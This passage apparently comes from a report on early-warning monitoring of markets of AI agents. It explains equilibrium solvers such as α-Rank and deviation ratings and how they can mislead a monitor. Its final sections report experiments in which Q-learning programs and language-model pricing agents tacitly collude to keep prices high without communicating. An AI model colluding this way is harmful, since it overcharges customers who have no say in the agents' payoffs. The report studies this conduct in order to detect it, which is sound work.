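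Hennes and colleagues expect their method to carry over to other kinds of games, but they tested it on zero-sum games. In such games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so an oracle is never rewarded for discovering collusion or cooperation. Both are possible in markets, and the oracle's success at rock-paper-scissors is only indirect evidence that it would find them there.

### Searching ahead of the population

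A monitor could run the same kind of search on a simulated copy of a live market. It would ask language models to write a program that earns as much as possible against the current mix, test the program, and add it to the table if it succeeds. Standard PSRO responds to an equilibrium, but the current mix is at least as useful a target because it contains the rivals that a user's new agent would face now.

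In the original table for the Hold and Undercut market, for example, all-Undercut is stable, which is good for buyers. But suppose the oracle writes Reset, a program that draws rivals' prices upwards like the resetting programs in online shops, and simulation shows that it earns 2.5 on average against Undercut. Sellers in an all-Undercut market earn about 2 each, so the first to switch to Reset would gain. The low-price state would no longer be an equilibrium, even though no seller had yet changed programs.

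A monitor that searched for profitable responses to undercutting might have found such a strategy and simulated its effect on buyers before software companies sold it. To predict where the market would settle, the monitor would also need to estimate how well Reset does against Hold and against itself.

The monitor could repeat the search every week and record the largest gain it finds. A growing gain would mean that users have a growing incentive to try something new. If the strategies are readable programs, a person could check whether each one makes its money from a bug in the simulator, which is no threat to the real market, or from something that could be a threat, such as raising prices on a timer. Using several models for the search would make sense because users will probably ask different models to improve their agents, and Willis and colleagues found that models turn the same instruction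 into quite different strategies.

Finding a profitable strategy is much stronger evidence than failing to find one, because a successful program proves that the simulated mix is not an equilibrium, while a failed search may only mean that the models didn't produce the right strategy or made too few attempts. The monitor can retest a successful program with fresh plays to rule out luck. Each new strategy also makes the table more work to keep up to date. In a game with 10 interchangeable players, adding a sixth strategy raises the number of combinations from 1,001 to 3,003. A model update that changes how existing agents play can also make old entries obsolete.

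## Solving the estimated game

A payoff table lists what strategies earn against one another, but not which mix of them a population will settle into. The fourth claim in the case for early warning is that a solver can work out that mix from the table. Some solvers return mixes in which no agent gains by switching strategies, and others return a score for each strategy. Their results can conflict even for a market as simple as the one with Hold and Undercut.

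### Nash equilibrium and the choice among several

For the Hold and Undercut market, a Nash solver returns three equilibria: all-Hold, all-Undercut and the tipping point at 50% Hold. All three meet the definition of an equilibrium, so a monitor also has to check which of them the market returns to after a small disturbance. A solver that returned only one equilibrium would miss at least one state where the market could end up, and might also miss the tipping point.

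With more strategies, an analyst can take each possible subset, solve for the mix that gives all its members the same payoff, and check that no strategy outside the subset would earn more. Ten strategies have 1,023 such subsets, but 50 have more than 10^15. Computer scientists have proved that finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, a class of problems with no known fast method, although two-player zero-sum games are an exception.

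A monitor can partly avoid this difficulty by testing particular populations. If agents meet in pairs and there are 50 strategies, checking whether each population with a single strategy is an equilibrium takes only 2,450 comparisons. That check misses equilibria in which several strategies coexist, but the monitor can test any particular mix, including the current one, just as easily.

When a game has several equilibria, deciding which one to expect is called equilibrium selection. One criterion is payoff, which selects all-Hold because sellers earn 5 each there and only 2 each in all-Undercut. Another is risk dominance, which in a game with two strategies selects the one that earns more when the rival is equally likely to choose either. Hold and Undercut tie on this criterion because both earn 3 against such a rival.

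*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure that often selects risk-dominant equilibria. It starts with so much noise in the payoffs that players choose at random, then gradually reduces the noise and follows the resulting mix to an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues point out that adding copies of a strategy can change the result. In the pricing market, the procedure starts at 50% Hold, exactly on the tipping point. If the analyst lists Undercut twice under different names, it starts at one third Hold and ends at all-Undercut, although the market hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues correct for this by choosing a starting point that counts copies as one strategy.

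The current mix is usually a better guide for a monitor than any of these criteria, which are meant for cases where nobody knows where the players start. If 70% of sellers run Hold and the threshold is 50%, the market is heading for all-Hold, whichever equilibrium a criterion selects. For monitoring, a list of equilibria with their basins of attraction is more useful than a single selected equilibrium.

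### Nash averaging

Many solvers produce ratings, which summarise how well each strategy does. The simplest rating is the average payoff against every strategy in the table, but it depends on how often the table repeats a strategy. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed Nash averaging to remove this effect.

The input is a two-player zero-sum game. The method finds its Nash equilibria and selects the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the shares most evenly. Only one equilibrium has the highest entropy, because blending two equilibria of a zero-sum game always gives another, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) explains in a short proof. A strategy's rating, called its Nash average, is its expected payoff against the selected equilibrium.

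Rock-paper-scissors shows the effect of copies. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and in equilibrium each strategy has a one-third share. The table shows what happens when the analyst lists Rock twice.

| | Rock | Copy of Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff against all four | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Share in the highest-entropy equilibrium | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
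| Nash average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paper now looks best by average payoff, and Scissors looks worst. The Nash averages remain at zero, and the two versions of Rock split the original Rock's share.

Invariance to copies matters when a market contains thousands of near-copies, such as agents whose prompts differ by a few words. If an analyst entered all 9,216 programs that Willis and colleagues collected as separate strategies, variants of a few rules would fill the table. With invariance, the result does not depend on how finely the analyst divides strategies. The number of agents still matters, because a seller's profits depend on how many of its rivals undercut it.

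Near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies. If the second Rock earned 0.01 less than the first against every opponent, its share in the equilibrium would fall from one sixth to zero, while its rating would fall only from 0 to −0.01. A monitor should therefore check a strategy's rating before concluding from its share that it is about to disappear.

Ratings can also jump after a tiny change in payoffs. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents that beat each other in a cycle, then gradually add an advantage for the first agent. When this advantage reaches a critical size, the equilibrium jumps from an even split between the first and third agents to the first alone, and the second agent's rating drops from 0 to −1.5. A monitor that solved a new table every week could see such a jump even if no agent in the market had switched.

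Nash averaging doesn't apply directly to Hold and Undercut, because that game is not zero-sum. An analyst could make it zero-sum by scoring each seller's lead over its rival. Hold trails Undercut by 3 whenever they meet, so the method would put all the equilibrium's weight on Undercut. But in the original game an all-Hold market is stable, because sellers who hold earn more from one another than an undercutter earns from them.

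### α-Rank

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) rates strategies using a theoretical model of evolution. It calculates from a payoff table what share of the time a population would spend using each strategy over the very long run. It can handle games that are not zero-sum and games with more than two players.

In the simplest version, a population of m agents all use the same strategy until one agent switches to another at random. Pairs of agents then compare payoffs repeatedly. An agent that earns f copies one that earns g with probability

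1 / (1 + e^(α(f − g))).

The parameter α is the strength of selection. At α = 0, copying is a coin toss, and at a high α an agent almost always copies a better-paid one and almost never a worse-paid one. The method assumes that new strategies appear so rarely that each takes over the population or dies out before the next arrives. Taking over is called fixation. If the new strategy earns d more than the old one however many agents use it, the probability of fixation is

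ρ = (1 − e^(−αd)) / (1 − e^(−αmd)),

or 1/m if d is zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, Paper earns 1 against Rock and Rock earns −1, so the payoff difference d is 2. With 50 agents and α = 0.1, a single Paper player has an 18% chance of taking over a population of Rock players, while a single Rock player has about a 0.001% chance of taking over a population of Paper players. With no payoff difference, the chance would be 2%.

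These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its states are the uniform populations. With n strategies in the table, a new arrival moves the population from one given strategy to another with probability ρ/(n − 1). The α-Rank scores are the chain's stationary distribution, which is the share of time it spends in each state over the long run.

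α-Rank's scores depend on how many copies of a strategy the analyst lists. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy scores one third. If the analyst lists Rock twice, Paper scores 40%, while Scissors and each copy of Rock score 20%. Two of the three possible newcomers beat Scissors but only one beats Paper, so a Scissors population lasts half as long as a Paper population. With 1,000 copies of Rock and strong selection, Paper's score would approach 50% and Scissors's score would fall to about 0.05%.

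That sensitivity can be realistic, because users will try Rock more often if many vendors each promote their own version of it. If the copies exist only in the analyst's list, however, the sensitivity is an error. The analyst can correct it by merging near-copies, or by setting the chance of each new strategy to match how often users actually try it.

α-Rank has the advantage that it can describe cycles, where a population never settles. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied it to ten programs that play simulated football and found that several beat each other in cycles. Six programs had positive scores, and the other four had scores near zero. For a monitor, a positive score suggests that a strategy could keep returning. A score near zero suggests that other strategies would displace it, provided the table includes the relevant rivals.

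Omidshafiei and colleagues describe two ways of calculating payoffs, and applying the method to Hold and Undercut requires choosing one. For a single population, they focus on the version that uses only what two strategies earn against each other. Against each other, Undercut earns 4 and Hold earns 1, so Undercut's score is close to 100%. The payoffs of 5 between two Hold sellers and 2 between two Undercut sellers do not affect the score.

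The other version uses what each strategy earns against the whole population, which better suits sellers who meet many rivals. In a market of 50 sellers with α = 1, a single Hold seller has about a 1 in 2 million chance of taking over an all-Undercut market. A single Undercut seller has the same chance of taking over an all-Hold market, so each program scores 50%.

For any game with two strategies, this version has a simple formula. Let a and b be Hold's payoffs against Hold and Undercut, and c and d Undercut's payoffs against the same two rivals. Then

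ln(Hold's score / Undercut's score) = α(m − 1)(a + b − c − d) / 2.

In the original table, a + b and c + d are both 6, so the scores are equal. A positive difference favours Hold and means the tipping point is below 50%.

### Deviation ratings

In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) sought ratings that copies of a strategy would not change in any game, including many-player games that are not zero-sum. Instead of Nash equilibrium, they use coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate through a shared signal that recommends a strategy to each of them. No player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always use one particular strategy.

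A coin toss can be the signal in the pricing market. On heads both sellers run Hold, and on tails both run Undercut. A seller who follows the coin earns 5 or 2, which averages 3.5. If the rival follows the coin, a seller who always holds earns 5 or 1, and one who always undercuts earns 4 or 2. Both average 3. Ignoring the coin therefore lowers a seller's average by 0.5, so following it is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

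The deviation rating of a strategy is the expected change in payoff from always using it instead of following the signal. The rating is zero or negative, because nobody can gain from ignoring an equilibrium signal. Many signals qualify, so the method looks for the one that makes ignoring it as costly as possible:

1. Find the signal that makes the largest gain from any deviation as small as possible.
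2. Fix the ratings of the strategies that reach this largest gain.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until every strategy has a rating.

Each round is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, and there are at most as many rounds as strategies. In the pricing market, the fair coin is the best signal, and both pricing programs have a rating of −0.5.

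A copy of a strategy gives players another way to follow the signal or deviate from it, but it doesn't change the possible gains from deviating. The ratings depend only on those gains, so they don't change either. In rock-paper-scissors, all the ratings are zero with or without a second Rock. In any two-player zero-sum game, deviation ratings match Nash averages apart from a constant.

A monitor can use deviation ratings to see which strategies are competitive at a particular equilibrium, but not which stable state the market is closer to. Two strategies can have tied ratings without being equally common or equally likely to spread. The equilibrium relies on a shared random signal, a mathematical device that real sellers don't have.

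### Early warning or false alarm?

Suppose fiercer price wars reduce the payoff to each of two Undercut sellers from 2 to 1.2. Undercut is still the best response to Undercut, because a seller who switched to Hold would earn only 1. The table compares the solvers' results before and after the change.

| | Payoff of 2 | Payoff of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria | All-Hold, all-Undercut and 50% Hold | All-Hold, all-Undercut and 17% Hold |
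| α-Rank scores (50 sellers, α = 1) | 50% for each program | Over 99.99% for Hold |
| Deviation ratings | −0.5 for each program | −0.17 for each program |

α-Rank moves almost all its weight to Hold, while a market of undercutters is still stable against small disturbances. If every seller currently undercuts and one of the 50 tries Hold, that seller earns 1.08 and the rest earn about 1.26. A monitor that expected an immediate switch to high prices would have raised a false alarm.

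The change in α-Rank still reflects a real fall, from a half to a sixth, in the share of sellers needed to tip the market from Undercut to Hold. A vendor that made Hold the default for 20% of sellers would now start a shift to high prices, whereas before the sellers would have drifted back to Undercut. The change in α-Rank would therefore be a useful early warning for buyers.

How urgent the warning is depends on the size of the market, which the scores hide.

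| | 50 sellers | 1,000 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Hold's α-Rank score | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| Probability that one new Hold seller takes over | About 1 in 30 | About 1 in 1.1 billion |
| Average wait if one seller tries Hold each day | About a month | About 3 million years |

In the small market, only nine sellers need to adopt Hold to pass the threshold, which can happen through a run of chance copying. In the large market, at least 167 sellers would have to adopt Hold against their own interest. The scores are the same for both markets because they compare the rate of moving from Undercut to Hold with the rate of moving back. In the large market, moving back is much rarer than moving to Hold, so over millions of years the market would spend nearly all its time at Hold.

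This is the strongest reason not to treat solver outputs as forecasts. They describe where a population may settle, or how it divides its time in the long run, but not how long it takes to get there. A monitor can give some information about timing by reporting the fixation probabilities and an estimate of how often users try new strategies. Even then, the waits in the table assume that sellers experiment one at a time. If 170 of the 1,000 sellers tried Hold in the same week, perhaps after a popular recommendation, the market could tip immediately.

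α-Rank can also exaggerate small changes. With 1,000 sellers and α = 1, reducing the payoff between undercutters from 2 to just 1.99 raises Hold's score from 50% to over 99%. The tipping point moves only from 50% to 49.7%. In a large market with two strategies, the score therefore does little more than indicate which side of 50% the threshold lies on. Reporting the threshold itself would be clearer.

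The deviation ratings remain tied after the change, so a monitor that looked only at the ranking would miss it. Their common value does move towards zero, because all-Undercut is becoming less stable. The best signal is now a biased coin that recommends Undercut five times in six. The coin favours the weaker state so that sellers expect to lose the same amount by deviating from either state, and the bias does not predict more undercutting. If the payoff fell below 1, all-Undercut would stop being an equilibrium and the ratings would jump to 0 for Hold and −1 for Undercut, but by then sellers would already be better off switching.

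### Selection strength and noisy payoffs

The payoff table does not determine α, so Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and raising it until the ranking stops changing. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, Paper scores highest at intermediate values of α, but the three strategies tie at high values. The Nash equilibrium of the same game gives Rock 1/16, Paper 5/8 and Scissors 5/16. The tie at high α shows that each strategy can displace another, while the ranking at intermediate α may better describe a population whose members imitate less consistently.

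The original tie between Hold and Undercut is fragile for a similar reason. The formula for the scores includes each seller among its own possible rivals. Removing this simplification in a market of 50 sellers lowers Hold's score from 50% to 43% at α = 0.1 and to 5% at α = 1. A monitor could estimate α from records of how often sellers switch to programs that earn slightly more or much more. Without such records, it should at least report scores for a range of α values.

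At infinite α, only the direction of each payoff difference matters, not its size. Suppose sellers form two groups, and each seller meets only rivals from the other group. With a small amount of random switching, all-Hold and all-Undercut each score about 50%, and still do when the payoff between undercutters falls from 2 to 1.2. The scores change only once that payoff reaches 1 and all-Undercut is about to lose its stability. They would change earlier with a finite α, so a monitor meant to give advance notice should use a finite α.

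The infinite version does make it easier to calculate how much data is needed. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, studied α-Rank with payoffs estimated from a limited number of noisy plays. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the infinite version gives the exact ranking if the number of plays of each combination exceeds

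8M² ln(2SK/δ) / Δ².

Here, payoffs lie between −M and M, S is the number of combinations, K is the number of players, and Δ is the smallest payoff difference the method has to compare. If payoffs from single encounters between sellers range from 0 to 10, subtracting 5 from every payoff gives M = 5 without affecting any comparison. The original market has four combinations and a smallest difference of 1, so 95% confidence requires about 1,150 plays of each combination. When the payoff between undercutters falls to 1.2, the smallest difference is 0.2 and the requirement rises to about 28,800. The method therefore needs the most data just before a stable state disappears.

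Rowland and colleagues reduce the number of plays needed by choosing them adaptively. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each payoff and stops sampling a comparison once the two intervals no longer overlap. When the number of plays is fixed, requiring high confidence can make the results less accurate. In the football game, one version of the algorithm used most of its 100,000 plays on a few close comparisons and got many of the others wrong. A monitor could avoid this by first checking the comparisons that affect the current state of the market.

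They also show how to turn uncertainty about payoffs into a range for each strategy's score. By the formula for the pricing market, an error of up to 0.05 in each payoff moves the tipping point by at most five percentage points, but with 50 sellers and α = 1 it could put Hold's α-Rank score anywhere from 0.7% to 99.3%. Sampling error could therefore easily trigger an alarm based on the score alone.

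All the solvers also depend on the list of strategies. A solver that is invariant to copies is unaffected by redundant entries, but it cannot add missing strategies, so a monitor still needs a search method such as policy-space response oracles to find them.

Large games are a problem even for the faster solvers. α-Rank takes time proportional to the cube of the number of strategy combinations, and each linear program for deviation ratings needs a variable for every combination. *α^α-Rank* (2019) uses random sampling to extend α-Rank to larger games. For many markets, merging similar strategies before solving the game is more practical.

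### Rating language models

Researchers have recently used these methods to compare language models. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect users' votes between two models' answers and turn them into Elo ratings, a system from chess. These ratings depend on which prompts users submit, so a model can rise if many similar prompts suit it.

To reduce this effect, Liu and colleagues treated evaluation as a game with three players. Two choose models, and the third chooses prompts and scores points when the models' answers differ in quality. Seventeen models answered 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, also Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. With 250 copies, its Elo ranking fell considerably, while its equilibrium ranking stayed first even with 500. The researchers acknowledge that it may have ranked first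 partly because the judge favoured its own answers, but the comparison between the rating methods doesn't depend on why it ranked first.

Marris and colleagues built a similar game from models' results on the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark. In data from August 2024, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first place, and each was strong on a different task. Average scores would have ranked the four, but the ranking would have depended on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark included.

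Neither game contains payoffs from models dealing with one another, so the ratings are weak evidence of how a market of agents would develop. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer by calculating deviation ratings for six models that played social dilemmas against each other. GPT-4o had the worst average rank in every arrangement that could be rated. The models could not be rated in games where partners changed each round and saw one another's records, because no sensible payoff table summarised those games. The same difficulty would arise in a marketplace where sellers' reputations affect every later trade.

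Ratings can also change the mix of models that people use. Liu and colleagues simulated developers who repeatedly released the model with the highest rating. Under Elo ratings, successive models specialised in the skills that the initial prompts tested most often, while under equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills. If users choose their agents from a leaderboard, its rating method influences which agents they choose, so a monitor should record changes to the method along with model updates and new default settings.

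## Which equilibria are harmful: the case of pricing algorithms

Solvers find stable states from the agents' own payoffs, which don't show how those states affect anyone else. In the invented pricing market, all-Hold and all-Undercut resist newcomers equally well, but buyers pay much more in all-Hold. The fifth claim in the case for early warning is that observers can recognise which stable states are harmful. To do so, they need a measure of harm and a decision about whose losses count. Pricing algorithms are a good test because researchers have studied them closely, and because high prices hurt customers, who are not in the sellers' payoff table.

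### Welfare and the price of anarchy

Social welfare is the total payoff of everyone whose interests count. The welfare efficiency of a state is its welfare divided by the highest welfare that any state could produce. The price of anarchy is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. As *Cities at Play* (2026) explains, the name comes from games in which agents acting for themselves may end up with little welfare. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) describes it as the loss that remains even if a benevolent coordinator chooses the equilibrium.

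Sellers in the pricing market earn 5 each in all-Hold and 2 each in all-Undercut, so the price of anarchy among them is 2.5. Undercutting therefore looks harmful when only sellers' earnings are counted. Suppose buyers gain the following amounts from each pair of sellers.

| Pair of sellers | Sellers' total payoff | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run Hold | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| One runs each program | 5 | 11 | 16 |
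| Both run Undercut | 4 | 14 | 18 |

When welfare includes buyers, all-Undercut produces the highest welfare and all-Hold is the worst equilibrium, with a price of anarchy of 18/14, or about 1.3. This reverses which equilibrium to avoid, but the sellers' incentives, the equilibria and the tipping point stay the same.

The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale starts. If every seller received a fixed extra income of 10, none would have a reason to behave differently, but the price of anarchy among sellers would fall from 2.5 to 15/12 (1.25). *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) avoids this problem in traffic games by counting only what participants save relative to the highest cost they would accept to take part. Willis and colleagues also avoid it by using a scale that runs from the worst possible total to the best.

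How much welfare an equilibrium can lose varies greatly between games. In one example in *Cities at Play*, the price of anarchy exceeds 50 when a parameter of the game is 0.01 and grows without limit as the parameter approaches zero. For the auctions in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, the price of anarchy is at most e/(e − 1), about 1.58, so every pure equilibrium has at least 63% of the best possible welfare. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) reports 99.2% of the best possible welfare at a typical equilibrium of auctions among AI models, and 98.8% at an unfavourable one.

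Such high efficiency suggests that the right bidder usually wins, but it is little evidence about the price, because a payment moves money between parties without changing the total. If all bidders bid low and the same bidder still won, the seller could lose most of its revenue with no loss of efficiency. A monitor should therefore report the agents' payoffs and the outsiders' gains separately, as well as their sum.

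### The collusion index

Research on pricing mostly uses the collusion index, which Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello applied to pricing algorithms in 2020:

index = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

Here π is the sellers' average profit, π_N is their profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and π_M is their profit if they set prices jointly, as a monopolist would. The index is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits.

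Many later experiments use the same market as Calvano and colleagues. The sellers' products are similar but not identical, each unit costs 1 to make, and customers can also buy nothing. Seller i, charging p(i), wins this share of potential customers:

q(i) = e^((2 − p(i))/0.25) / D,

where D is 1 plus the sum of e^((2 − p(j))/0.25) over all sellers j.

The same formula gives the customers' total gain, which is 0.25 × ln D. The table applies it to a market with two sellers.

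| | Price equal to cost | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.93 |
| Sellers' total profit | 0 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Customers' gain | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Welfare efficiency | 100% | 99% | 85% |
| Potential customers who buy nothing | 1% | 6% | 27% |

When the price rises from the competitive to the monopoly level, customers lose more than half of their gain from trade, about 1.7 units for every unit that sellers gain. Welfare efficiency falls only from 99% to 85%, because most of the customers' loss goes to the sellers. The collusion index rises from 0% to 100%, so it detects this kind of harm much better than welfare efficiency does.

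But the index can also miss harm, because it measures profit, not price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version of the market with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. If all four sellers charged about 2.71, they would earn no more than at 1.33, so the index would be zero. Yet only 19% of potential customers would buy anything, compared with 98% at the competitive price. Lee therefore also reports a price index, which replaces the profits in the formula with prices.

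Outside a simulation, a monitor must also estimate costs and demand, and errors in either can distort the index. If the two sellers in the table both charge 1.70, the index is 71%. A monitor that estimated everything else correctly but took their unit cost to be 1.20 instead of 1.00 would calculate 25%.

### High prices without communication

The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. For each combination of recent prices, the program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge next. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

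new estimate = old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate for the next round − old estimate).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimated value, but it sometimes tries a random price to learn more.

Two such programs, with identical settings and no means of communicating except their prices, learned to charge well above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both returned to high prices. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. The programs took about 1.5 million rounds to learn this behavior.

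The experiment showed that simple programs can learn to collude, but not whether competing sellers would choose programs and settings that lead to collusion. Two later studies treat that choice as a meta-game and reach opposite conclusions.

### Choosing a trained pricing policy

Luo and colleagues assume that sellers train their programs in a simulator before using them, so the slow learning costs them nothing. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning programs and sorted the 1,000 resulting policies by two measures. Paired cooperativeness is the profit a policy earns with the partner it trained with, averaged over all starting prices. Cooperative robustness is the profit it earns against an opponent that plays a best response to it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always-cooperate scores well with a cooperative partner but badly against a best responder, which would always defect. Tit-for-tat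 scores well against both, because the best response to it is to cooperate.

| Group | Profit with training partner | Profit against a best responder |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robust colluding | Top third | Top third |

A seller chooses one of three groups of policies and a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005 for live play, which gives nine meta-strategies. A tenth starts with a random policy and learns at a rate of 0.5. The researchers repeatedly drew one policy for each meta-strategy, simulated every pairing for 10,000 rounds (about three months of 15-minute price changes), and solved the resulting payoff tables. They never matched a policy with itself or its training partner, because policies trained together can reach an index above 80% with little or no further learning.

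When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, the pure equilibrium had both choosing a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate, and the index was about 70%. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, they mixed this choice with robust colluding policies, which gave an index of about 50%. Sellers can therefore end up with high prices when each chooses what is best for itself.

Those figures seem to describe prices after the programs had adapted to each other. Each seller in the pure equilibrium earned an average of 0.28 a round over all 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.22 under competition and 0.34 under monopoly, which implies an index of about 50%. Two fast learners from the less colluding group also earned 0.28 each. A monitor that classified programs by how they behaved when first installed would have missed that these "less colluding" sellers ended up about as expensive for customers as the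 sellers in the pure equilibrium.

The incentive to choose a colluding policy was also small. Against the maximum-entropy equilibrium, a seller who switched to a fast learner from the less colluding group would lose only about 0.001 in profit a round, roughly 1% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. When sellers had more learning rates to choose from, between 0.3 and 0.7, a mix of robust colluding policies replaced the colluding policies in the equilibrium, with an index of about 40%. Luo and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that collusion does not depend on one exact setting, but the level of collusion evidently depends on which policies are available.

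Sellers also colluded less when they had less time to adapt. After 3,000 rounds, or about a month, the equilibrium put 83% of its weight on the slowest-learning robust policies, and its payoffs imply an index of roughly 20%. With so little time, sellers did better with a policy that was hard to exploit from the start.

Unequal costs had the largest effect. When one seller's unit cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, the low-cost seller chose policies that colluded less because it could profit by undercutting. The high-cost seller mostly chose robust policies to protect itself, and collusion did not last. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 75.9% even when one seller's cost was double the other's, but their two programs used identical settings, whereas Luo and colleagues let each seller choose settings to suit its costs.

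### Does collusion require coordinated design?

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue that strongly collusive pricing requires designers to coordinate their choice of algorithms, which the paper calls orchestration. In their meta-game, two designers each choose the learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate (the share of prices chosen at random) of an untrained Q-learning program. Each setting has ten possible values, which gives 1,000 designs and a million pairings. The researchers simulated each pairing 40 times for 40,000 rounds and averaged the profit over all rounds.

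They found a single pure equilibrium, in which both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278. Prices are erratic and only slightly above the competitive level, partly because of these settings. Each program tries a random price in more than a quarter of rounds, so both follow their learned policies at once only about half the time. Profit in the next round counts for only 22% as much as profit now, so a threat of later punishment has little effect.

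Some pairs of designs earned more in total, but at least one designer could have gained by switching. None of these pairs produced the steady high price, or focal price, that Calvano and colleagues observed. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that a focal price probably requires both coordination between the designers and a payoff that counts only profits earned after learning has finished.

| | Luo and colleagues | Carissimo and colleagues |
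|---|---|---|
| What sellers choose | A type of trained policy and a learning rate | Learning rate, discount factor and exploration rate |
| Cost of initial learning | None | Counts in full |
| Live play | 10,000 rounds | 40,000 rounds |
| Products | Similar | Identical, so the cheapest seller takes all sales |
| Collusion in equilibrium | Index of about 50–70% | Prices slightly above competitive |

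The length of play can't explain the difference by itself. Longer play increased collusion in the study by Luo and colleagues, yet the study with four times as many rounds found less of it. Untrained programs had enough time to collude. Two fast learners that started with random policies reached an index of about 65% within 10,000 rounds, although most trained policies could exploit them.

The equilibrium depends on how researchers count profit. When Carissimo and colleagues scored programs only on what they had learned by the end, the equilibrium discount factor rose from 0.22 to 0.99 and the exploration rate from 0.278 to 0.44. Losses from experimenting no longer lowered a program's score, and future profits mattered almost as much as present ones. Luo and colleagues take a middle position, ignoring profits during training but counting every round of live play.

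The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they allow different strategies. In the meta-game of Luo and colleagues, sellers can install a policy that already keeps prices high and punishes cuts. In the meta-game of Carissimo and colleagues, every program has to learn in the live market and explore at a constant rate, so a designer can't choose to reduce exploration over time. Carissimo and colleagues maintain that a fixed exploration rate can always be a best response, but their million pairings include only fixed rates. Neither study changed its assumptions one at a time to match the other's, and the difference in products may also contribute.

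Free training is the more realistic assumption when a software vendor can simulate both sides of a market. Such a vendor can train cooperative policies without an agreement between the sellers who will use them. The case for orchestration is stronger when competing sellers buy from the same vendor, because their programs may have trained together.

### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because their training data already covers pricing and competition. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used and told each agent to maximise its long-run profit. Within 300 rounds, the agents reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed protecting profitability than when it mentioned that lower prices increase sales. When the researchers rewound finished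 games and replaced an agent's notes with a concern about price wars, prices rose, which is good evidence that such reasoning helps to keep them high.

The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. With the prompt about profitability, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the other prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

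Luo and colleagues tested whether such agents would be a rational choice for sellers. They compared six setups of GPT-5 Mini, which differed in the advice in the prompt and the history of earlier games the model could read. Two setups were equilibria, each with profits close to the full-collusion level after 50 rounds. In one, the agent had a history of games against tit-for-tat and advice to predict its rival and respond to it. In the other, it had a history of games against a robust colluding Q-learner and no advice. An agent with neither history nor advice charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. The agent with the tit-for-tat history could restore high prices after a long spell of competition by repeatedly trying a high price until some rivals followed. A monitor should therefore not assume that a price war has permanently ended collusion.

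Markets where sellers use different models can behave quite differently from markets where they all use the same one. Lee tested four inexpensive models with little or no reasoning in the four-seller market, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers used the same model, the collusion index was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers earned no more than competitive profits, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Luo and colleagues found that the same model, GPT-5 Nano, mostly went straight to the competitive price. Their version of the game allowed only four prices, none above the monopoly price, so the model could not drift past it.

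Mixing models didn't reliably protect customers. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, because Gemini opened with the highest prices. Gemini then earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would have found one that benefited from the high price, rather than Gemini, which had established it.

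In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured price directly in markets with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed patient agents to maximise profit over a long period and short-sighted agents to maximise it over a short one.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
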